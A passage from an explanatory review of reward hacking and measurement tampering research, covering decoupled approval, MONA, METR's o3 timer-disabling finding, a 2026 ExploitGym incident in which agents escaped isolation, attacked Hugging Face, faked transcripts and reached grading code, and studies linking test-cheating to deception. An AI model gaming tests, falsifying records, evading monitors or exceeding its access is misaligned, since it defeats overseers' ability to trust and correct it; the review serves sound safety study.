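3. The overseer rates the query. The rating reaches the agent through the blocks, which the action in step 1 may have moved.
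4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating that arrived.

Suppose the overseer gives a rating of 1 for picking up an apple and 0 for pushing a block, but pushing the block adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. If the overseer rated the action taken, pushing would earn 10 and picking up the apple would earn 1, so the agent would learn to push. With decoupling, the agent pushes the block in half of all steps regardless of which action the query is about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to the ratings for both actions. Picking up the apple then averages 6 and pushing averages 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1 even though the overseer never noticed any tampering.

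Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every rating. Because that amount doesn't depend on the query, its effect on the policy averages out to zero. They tested the method with two standard learning algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
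| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rewards the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. The agents trained on approval of their own actions did not seek out blocks, but they threw or carried one if they came across it on the way to an apple. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the level of the agent that had nothing to gain from it, and lowered the score by about 7%. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered the score by about 20%. Most of these figures are averages of two training runs, which gave similar results.

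The experiment does not test the method's largest difficulty, which is getting accurate approval from people. The approval came from a neural network already trained on the task with the true rewards, so its estimates of how good each action was were almost exact. A human overseer would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out and foresee where they would lead. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate, although Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

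The proof also excludes actions that inflate only their own ratings. For example, an assistant that convinces its user that flattery is valuable raises only the user's rating of flattery. Decoupling would not cancel this out, because later queries about flattery would receive the inflated ratings. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect the method would still work if such actions were rare enough during training.

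### Blocking the camera first and scoring later

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the idea of ignoring later rewards to language models as well as to a grid. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects afterwards. A MONA agent chooses the action with the highest value of

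immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

One of the three test environments for MONA is a grid with blocks and a camera. The designers want the agent to push one block to the goal, but it can get more reward by blocking the camera first and then scoring twice. If each score is worth 1 point, ordinary training credits the camera-blocking move with the 2 points that follow, which is more than the 1 point from the intended plan. Under MONA, later points do not count towards that move. The move brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use in a block in front of the camera gives it no approval. Pushing a block towards the goal earns approval, so the agent learns to do that instead. As with decoupled approval,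 the overseer does not have to recognise the tampering, as long as they have no reason to encourage it.

Farquhar and colleagues report that ordinary training produced the reward hack in all three environments and MONA did not. For the grid, they used a small neural network and value iteration, a method that calculates the best policy from a table of states and actions. The camera result is therefore mainly evidence about which behaviour each objective favours, and gives little indication of how readily an agent would discover the trick in a larger world. The REALab experiment has a similar limitation, because the researchers placed the blocks, and so the opportunity to tamper, in the same room as the apples. Both experiments were simulations, so neither measures how often a physical robot would interfere with its own sensors.

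In another environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA received less training reward but wrote better programs. The ordinary model exploited weak tests it had written itself rather than altering existing ones, which requires two steps that are each useless without the other.

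Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it can still gain by influencing its current reward or the approval it is about to receive. MONA does not help when a single action can corrupt a sensor, as it could for the REALab agents that pushed blocks they happened to meet. A MONA agent also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. MONA can therefore reduce measurement tampering without preventing evaluator manipulation.

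The restriction on approval conflicts with the case for grounded rewards. Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking over several steps could return if the approval depended on actual outcomes. An overseer who waits to see the bank balance before approving a business decision gives the agent a reason to corrupt that balance. MONA therefore needs what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, and has the drawback they describe. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, and an agent trained with MONA on that overseer's approval would not have learned to play it.

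Farquhar and colleagues accepted this drawback. They proposed MONA for future agents whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They also found that the approval could work well even when based on noisy estimates of an action's future value.

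## Coding agents that altered tests, timers and scoring

Software development is the largest existing trial of environmental rewards. A developer can easily run a program thousands of times, and tests or a clock can score it without anyone reading the code. A coding agent also often works on the same computer as the tests, the clock and the scoring program, much as the REALab agents shared a room with the blocks that carried their reward. This gives the agent an opportunity to tamper with its score, even if nobody designed one into the task.

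### Weak tests, changed tests and copied answers

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that returns the number of days in any month, and the tests cover only January and April. The agent could exploit this gap by returning 31 for January and 30 for every other month, but a test for February would expose the error. If the agent instead edits the test file, adding tests does not help, because the agent can edit those too. The developers have to prevent the agent from changing the test file or the process that runs it.

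Copying is also a blind spot, but better tests cannot remove it. An agent that is supposed to write a program from scratch may find a finished version and submit that. The copy works, so it would pass even exhaustive tests. The designers wanted to know whether the agent could write the program, but a score based on results does not depend on where the program came from.

Published rates of "reward hacking" or "cheating" usually combine all three, so they are an upper limit on the rate of detected tampering.

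### What METR found in 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the best-known measurements in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 reward hacked in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). On RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended AI research problems, it did so in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%). In one RE-Bench task, where the goal was to make a training script faster, o3 cheated in every run.

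METR thinks the difference probably arises because agents can see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench but usually not in HCAST. RE-Bench also gives a higher score for every further improvement, so honest work never reaches a maximum score. This may also encourage agents to cheat, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The clearest case of tampering came from a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. An honest measurement goes roughly as follows.

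1. The scoring program computes the correct answer by a reliable method.
2. It starts a clock and runs the agent's code, which sends instructions to the graphics chip.
3. It waits for the chip to finish and stops the clock.
4. It compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

Step 3 has to include a wait because the main processor only hands over the instructions and can carry on while the chip is still calculating. o3 submitted code that turned off this wait. Suppose handing over the instructions takes 0.1 milliseconds and the calculation takes another 50. The clock then shows 0.1 milliseconds instead of 50.1, so the code appears about 500 times faster than it is. o3's code also found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed in step 1, and returned it as its own.

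This is what Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. Measuring both speed and correctness gave no protection, because the agent's code ran alongside the scoring code and had access to both measurements.

METR later asked o3 ten times whether such a solution matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. o3 could therefore tell what the user wanted, but it may not have considered this while it was working, since a model may recognise a problem only when asked about it.

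Two small independent tests support the finding. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project from an AI safety course, reran the training-script task and found reward hacking in 10 of 10 runs, as judged by a language model. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to 3 of 10. The project also found signs that o3 was aware of being evaluated. Perhaps o3 treats a high score as the goal when a task looks like a test, and cheats less when the work seems to have a purpose.

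*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, one adapted from RE-Bench and the others about chess or a model's own shutdown. o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models were not always worse.

### Whether the rates have fallen

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the safety document released with the models, Anthropic reported that they hard-coded answers 67% and 69% less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Hard-coding means writing a program to fit the particular tests, as in the calendar example. These figures therefore measure how often the models exploited weak tests, and a model could improve on them without becoming less likely to alter a timer.

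Measurements from 2026 suggest that cheating is still common on long tasks. In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts with cheating as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The second figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

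Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds honestly in 35% of attempts at 20-hour tasks and by cheating in another 30%. Under the strict rule its success rate is 35% and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours, while under the lenient rule its success rate is 65% and its horizon is longer than 20 hours. For the estimate to rise from 11 hours to more than 270, cheating must account for a substantial share of the passes on long tasks, though the two horizons are not enough to calculate the exact share.

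For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-written summary of that study, gives a cheating rate of at least 16% among successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This rate can't be compared directly with o3's 30% on RE-Bench, because the tasks were different and the o3 figure covers unsuccessful runs as well.

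Developers seem to have reduced some exploits that they know about and test for. The figures for long, hard tasks show no comparable decline, and none separates altered tests and timers from copied answers or other kinds of cheating.

### The ExploitGym evaluation of July 2026

The largest known case of agents trying to tamper with a scorer began in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI test of several models' hacking ability. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software vulnerability, and the agent has to exploit it and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work in isolation and without internet access.

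The agents instead found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-authored the measurement tampering benchmarks with Roger and colleagues, to examine the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

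Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board.

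The designers wanted to measure whether an agent could exploit the named vulnerability, and they used the flag to measure this. Within hours, the agents had worked out from public material how to generate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, a blind spot like the ones above, so the agents could have stopped there and submitted it for full marks.

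The agents continued because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to expect a second check in which a model would read each transcript to see how the agent had obtained its flag. They called a run "poisoned" once the flag had appeared in its transcript too early. They then worked on three ways to make an illegitimate success look legitimate.

| Plan | What it would corrupt | How far the agents got by 13 July |
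|---|---|---|
| Replace the target software with a version that the named vulnerability could break | The test itself | Built altered versions, but no target is known to have run one |
| Falsify or erase parts of the transcripts | The evidence for the expected second check | Faked small parts of the record in about 7% of transcripts, with no known case of erasing an earlier entry |
| Tamper with the grading process | The calculation of the score | Learned some details of the scorer, but found no general way to fool it |

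All three are measurement tampering. The plan to falsify transcripts is also an attempt at evaluator manipulation, because the agents expected a language model to read and judge the transcript. Designers might add such a check to catch measurement tampering, and the agents planned to deceive it even though it did not exist in this case.

In at least 20% of the transcripts, the agents showed clear interest in altering the record. Earlier estimates, based on looser criteria, were around 50%. In every case METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer, not people. They did not try to falsify the reasoning itself. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the models never learned to guard against a scorer reading it.

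OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts to fake records that it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see. METR, however, found faked outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts. All the faked entries METR noticed were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

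### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, which might reveal how the grading was implemented. OpenAI puts more weight on the theft of solutions, and names attempts to look them up online as a primary driver of the incident.

METR's explanation fits the known facts better. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. Most of them also had the correct flag. According to OpenAI's account, agents were often still working on the attack days after finding the flag because of their reasoning about the grader. Solutions may still have mattered to agents whose tasks were solvable.

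Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. As with o3, recognising a problem did not stop them. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Some hesitated until another agent, which had no authority over them, gave them permission, and a few refused. The attack did not raise any agent's score.

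On 19 July, five agents built on earlier agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). This closely resembles the formal models by Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent can reach the program that computes its reward. Changing the settings interferes with the evaluation directly, unlike copying the grading code, which only lets an agent see how the measurement works.

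METR's counts of messages are more reliable than its conclusions about why agents sent them. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, and they spent six days at its offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and often adopted the perspective of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

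### What the incident reveals about training

The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating their capabilities, so a higher ExploitGym score would not have reinforced any behavior. Their persistence in pursuing the score suggests that they had acquired the tendency earlier, but METR's investigation did not cover how it arose in training.

OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors to review past training runs. It found that complex cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

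In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer, changed the time and was rewarded.

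The measurements in these examples were accurate. The copied library worked, and the post showed the right time. The reward measured the result but not how the agent reached it, and in both cases the agent exploited that blind spot. But the agent also practiced skills that tampering requires, such as searching its environment for weaknesses and gaining unauthorized access. Training can therefore prepare an agent to tamper with measurements even if it never does so during training.

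An overseer who approved or rejected each step, as in MONA, could have withheld approval when the agent took administrator rights. A reward based only on the final result provides no such check. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A reward that was supposed to depend on results then also depends on a judgment of the agent's conduct, and the agent could mislead the grader making that judgment.

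Factors other than rewarded cheating could also explain the July attack. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents had also begun leaving one another messages during training in May, and training had reinforced some of this unauthorised communication. In the evaluation, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and agents had no honest way to succeed at the impossible tasks.

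Whatever the models had learned in training, their behavior also depended strongly on the conditions of the evaluation. In a later test, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running during the original evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it improved them after studying the incident.

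METR has argued that investigators of such incidents should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI partly answers this in its review, where it found that the rate of cheating rose and that cheating earned reward in specific cases. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. A rising rate within one training run is not enough to separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effects of everything else the model learned at the same time. That requires a controlled experiment on models that learn to cheat in training, such as the one Anthropic published in 2025.

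## Whether learning one kind of cheating leads to the other

To find out whether cheating spreads, researchers train a model to cheat in one setting, test it in a new one, and compare it with a model that did not receive that training. Developers choosing between human ratings and measured rewards need to know whether a model that learns to please or mislead people becomes more likely to tamper with measurements, and whether one that learns to cheat tests becomes more likely to deceive people.

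### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether mild flattery could lead to tampering. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks in which the cheating became steadily more serious. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, later reproduced the sequence with small changes.

| Task | What the user asks for | What earns a high reward |
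|---|---|---|
| Political sycophancy | An answer to a political question, after the user has revealed their own views | Agreeing with the user |
| Flattery | A score for the user's poems, which are bad | Scoring them too highly |
| Checklist (two versions) | A report on whether every step before an expensive experiment was finished, when some were not | Reporting that all were finished |
| Own reward (test only) | The number of training episodes so far, which no file contains | Editing the program that computes the reward |

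In the last task, the folder the model searches also contains a test that checks whether anyone has changed the reward program. To hide its edit, the model has to change this test as well.

The model trained on all the earlier tasks edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in 7 of those 45 it also altered the test. A control model that had not trained on those tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

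Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to flatter users. The model tampered less often but did not stop. This suggests that flattery and tampering partly depend on the same learned tendency, although any retraining towards honest answers might have reduced the tampering.

The 45 cases do not show what flattery alone leads to, because the checklist tasks had already taught the model to write false records. McKee-Reid and colleagues' results separate the two steps better. Without training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,240 attempts. After training on sycophancy and flattery only, it produced 19 false reports in one of three runs and too few to continue the sequence in the other two. None of these runs led to reward tampering. In three further runs, the model could see its reward, reflect and try again while it generated training examples. Tampering appeared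 in two of them, though very rarely.

One objection is that the researchers designed these tasks for models to exploit. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a model can earn a high reward only by cheating, so training reinforces nothing else. In real training, cheating would probably account for a small share of the rewarded examples. Denison and colleagues partly answered this by mixing in ordinary requests, scored for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and got similar results. Some of the apparent deception was confusion. In many transcripts, the model tried to finish the missing checklist items itself, although the user had said it was too late.

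In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested how much exposure to exploitable tasks a model needs before it learns to cheat. A small model was trained to complete office-style workflows, some of which gave a higher reward if it broke a stated rule, such as a limit on calls to an outside service. Only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict. After 128 training updates, the model still broke the rule for the higher reward in 97.9% of attempts on new tasks that limited service calls. A model can therefore learn to cheat even when most of its training tasks don't reward cheating. However, Shen designed the loopholes, so the experiment does not show how common they are in practice.

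### Flattery that did not reach the tests

A more direct experiment showed a limit to how far flattery spreads. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of its own answers that agreed with a user's opinion. They compared the resulting model with the original and with a version trained on 500 unfiltered answers. The model trained to flatter became more likely to cheat on most of the other tasks they tested, which included telling people what they already believed and choosing unethical actions that would win approval.

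The model did not become more likely to cheat on the two tasks closest to measurement tampering. In one, it chose between a sound program and a list of special cases written to pass the tests, one of which was wrong. In the other, it sorted emails for a user and could hide a message accusing it of misconduct.

When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues trained the model on four tasks at once, it chose the test-fitting program 19 percentage points more often than before. One of the four tasks showed how many points a grader would give each answer. The trained model also referred more often in its written reasoning to how its answers would be evaluated. It may therefore have carried attention to the score, rather than a habit of pleasing people, over to the code task.

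Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate those two tendencies. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

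grader gap = (use of the style when the grader wants it) − (use of the style when the other authority wants it).

If one copy uses the style in 90% of its programs and the other in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero.

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided most with the authority it had learned to flatter. So a model that learns to flatter users does not necessarily start to serve the grader that computes its reward, even when it has documents describing what the grader rewards.

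Overall, flattery spreads fairly easily to other ways of pleasing people, but only weakly to falsifying records and tampering with the reward program. All of these experiments used models that are now old or small, and a more capable model might move from flattery to tampering more readily.

### From cheating tests to deceiving people

Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues) is the main evidence for the opposite direction. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

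Before reinforcement learning, some models trained on synthetic documents that described possible hacks in the style of ordinary web pages and articles. Others got a description in the prompt. The hacks included ending the test program early with a code that signals success, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, and adding a file that makes failed tests appear as passes. All three are measurement tampering. The models then trained on coding environments, taken from Anthropic's production systems, that were vulnerable to these hacks.

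Once the models had learned to hack, they also behaved worse in evaluations unrelated to unit tests. They cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. When one model worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. The models became more willing to deceive people even though their training reward came from tests and nobody had rewarded any of this behavior.

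*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. They had removed any harmful behaviour from the examples, according to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). The trained models preferred graders who knew less, and GPT-4.1 also tried to avoid shutdown and gave dangerous advice. The examples mixed written answers with code, so the experiment cannot show whether cheating a judge or cheating a test had more influence.

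Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models usually learned to hack, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. Much of the increase in misalignment came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant learns that its programme will expand if another human manager is caught breaking the rules, and can invent the violation. One small Olmo model framed the manager in 65% of trials, and a second training run of the same model did so in 39%. GPT-OSS-120B barely changed after learning to hack from descriptions in its prompt.

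Framing a colleague clearly involves deceiving people, so even this partial replication supports a link between the two kinds of cheating. But reading the documents about hacks made two of the four models more misaligned before they had hacked anything, so the cheating cannot account for all of the change in those runs. Anthropic had not seen this early effect in its own models.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer replication with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail. Only the runs that learned to hack became more misaligned on a combined score that covered deceiving users, framing a colleague and blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system. This design has the same weakness as the flattery sequence, because honest work could not earn the reward.

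Puri and Prakash also cite a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment in open models through reinforcement learning with an AI grader. Differences between models may explain much of the disagreement between replications. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning in only 2 of 12 open models, and more severe effects in larger models. Stopping training earlier usually avoided the misalignment. That work did not involve reward hacking, so it is only indirect evidence about why the replications differ.

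Some effects are narrower than a general change in character but still matter for honesty. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on programming problems with exploitable tests and compared the code of confirmed hacks with the reasoning written beside it. When the models had learned about the hacks from documents, their reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of hacks for the two Qwen models and nearly all of them for Llama and Gemma. The reward gave points for the format of the reasoning but none for concealment. An omission is weaker evidence of deception than a false statement, but someone who read only the reasoning would miss the cheating in either case.

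Højmark and colleagues found that a model's honesty can also come to depend on the grader. Across versions of o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on. In one test, an agent promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed it to finish the task. What the model had learned about the grader's preferences affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in the early one. The same was true in a test where an agent could falsify a regulatory report.

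The change in o3 may not have required much successful cheating. In March 2026, OpenAI examined part of o3's capabilities training and found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare while reasoning about grading and oversight increased. It found none of the openly malicious personas that earlier work on emergent misalignment had described. So a model can come to depend more on its grader without becoming the kind of model Anthropic reported.

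### Describing the hacks as acceptable

Anthropic also found that the wider effects depended heavily on how the training prompt described hacking. When one line added to the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

A plausible explanation is that what a model learns from a rewarded hack depends on its instructions. If the prompt forbids hacking, the reward also reinforces disobedience, and the model may learn to disregard what people want. The reward doesn't reinforce disobedience when the prompt permits hacking, because the model is doing what it was asked to do.

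Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect. One of their prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Models trained with such prompts learned to hack but had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to. Golechha and colleagues saw no such benefit. Their highest rates on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, but they ran each wording only once and used a training setting they later suspected of weakening emergent misalignment in general.

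The permission seems to work only if it is in the prompt during training. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach it beforehand, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The resulting model defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet after it learned to hack, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents. A developer who asked such a model for its opinion of reward hacking would learn little about how further training would affect it.

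In Hu and colleagues' experiment, forbidding hacks delayed them and made them less frequent, but did not prevent them. The models often hid or disguised the hacks in their reasoning. When asked, one model could identify the methods as hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

Shen had more success by adding a penalty to the reward whenever the model broke a stated rule. On tasks with a limit on outside calls, profitable violations fell to zero, compared with 70.8% for the model trained without the penalty. On 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through, the penalised model completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, against 53.1% for the other model. This shows that compliance, like cheating, can spread between tasks. But Shen's program could check every action, and the agent had no access to the checker. The REALab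 agents, which trained against an imperfect tampering detector, learned to avoid detection instead.

Inoculation prompting does not need a detector, but it does not stop the cheating and can speed it up. It may keep a model that cheats on tests from learning to deceive people, but the test results remain false. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied the method to both sycophancy and test-fitting code, so developers could in principle use it whether rewards come from human raters or the environment.

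### Switching a chatbot from ratings to measured rewards

When a developer trains a chatbot on human ratings and then on measured rewards, the evidence gives little reason to expect that flattery learned from the ratings would cause much tampering. The measured rewards are a larger risk. Jose and Stastny's models went from almost no hacking to nearly 100% within 24 training steps, without any training in flattery. Fixing the tests therefore matters more than removing sycophancy first, though removing it is still worthwhile because it reduced tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment.

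A chatbot like the one that confirmed false bookings might keep lying about matters the new reward did not measure, because the reward would not discourage those lies. Cheating on the new measurements could also make it more deceptive, even though its reward no longer depended on anyone's approval. Both possibilities weaken the case for using grounded rewards to stop models from manipulating evaluators.

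Earlier training on human feedback does not reliably protect against this. Meta had already trained Llama 3.3 with RLHF before Jose and Stastny trained it to hack, and it still became misaligned. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had also trained further after pretraining, was more resistant in Golechha and colleagues' replication, but they did not test whether that further training was the reason.

Adding human feedback afterwards has limits too. In Anthropic's study, ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the models behave well in conversation, but they remained misaligned when acting as agents. More varied safety training worked better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. OpenAI's results for o3 also varied by situation. Between the end of capabilities training and release, the rate of misaligned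 actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test about falsifying logs. But in a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, the rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, as the model more often underperformed on purpose.

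## The measurement tampering benchmark

Safety training can remove tampering in one situation and leave it in another, so developers also need ways to recognise a tampered result. Checking the readings again does not help, because in a fake positive every reading looks right. One line of research tries to extract the information from a model that predicts the results of an agent's actions, since that model may also represent what really happened, including any tampering.

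### A diamond and its cameras

The thought experiment behind this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. ARC first described it in 2021 and returned to it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. An owner keeps a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and has a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The prediction looks the same either way, and the owner wants to know which case it is.

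ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Training the model to answer "Is the diamond there?" on cases that people can check may not solve this problem, because in all those cases the diamond is there exactly when the cameras show one. The model could learn to report what the cameras will show, and nobody would notice until a thief fooled the cameras.

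ARC suggested looking at why the model predicts a diamond. In ordinary footage, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps it for a copy between two frames. The footage still looks continuous, but now the reason is that the robber studied the diamond and built something that resembles it. ARC argues that the normal explanation would fail even if the copy were accurate to the last atom. A detector could therefore learn the normal explanation from untampered footage and check whether it applies to each new case.

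ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires a precise account of what it means to "explain" a neural network's prediction, which ARC did not yet have. ARC also proposed easier test cases, such as a grid with two cameras that detect colours and a pressure plate that measures weight. A robot in the grid could trap the robber, or it could push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate. The research group EleutherAI has since tried anomaly detection on "quirky" language models, but those models had no sensors to tamper with.

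### Trusted cases, untrusted cases and the score

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research turned the vault problem into a benchmark of four datasets. Each case belongs either to a trusted set, which contains no tampering, or to an untrusted set. Detection methods may use the text that describes each case, its yes-or-no measurements and which set it belongs to. They may not use the ground-truth labels on the untrusted set, which Roger and colleagues kept for evaluation.

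The two sets resemble two stages of training, in which a developer first trains an AI to imitate people and then applies reinforcement learning. The developer still understands what the AI does after the first stage, but its behaviour may be too hard to follow after the second. A developer could label examples of successful tampering only with a further check that the tampering had not fooled, so the trusted set contains none, and a detector has to recognise such tampering without them.

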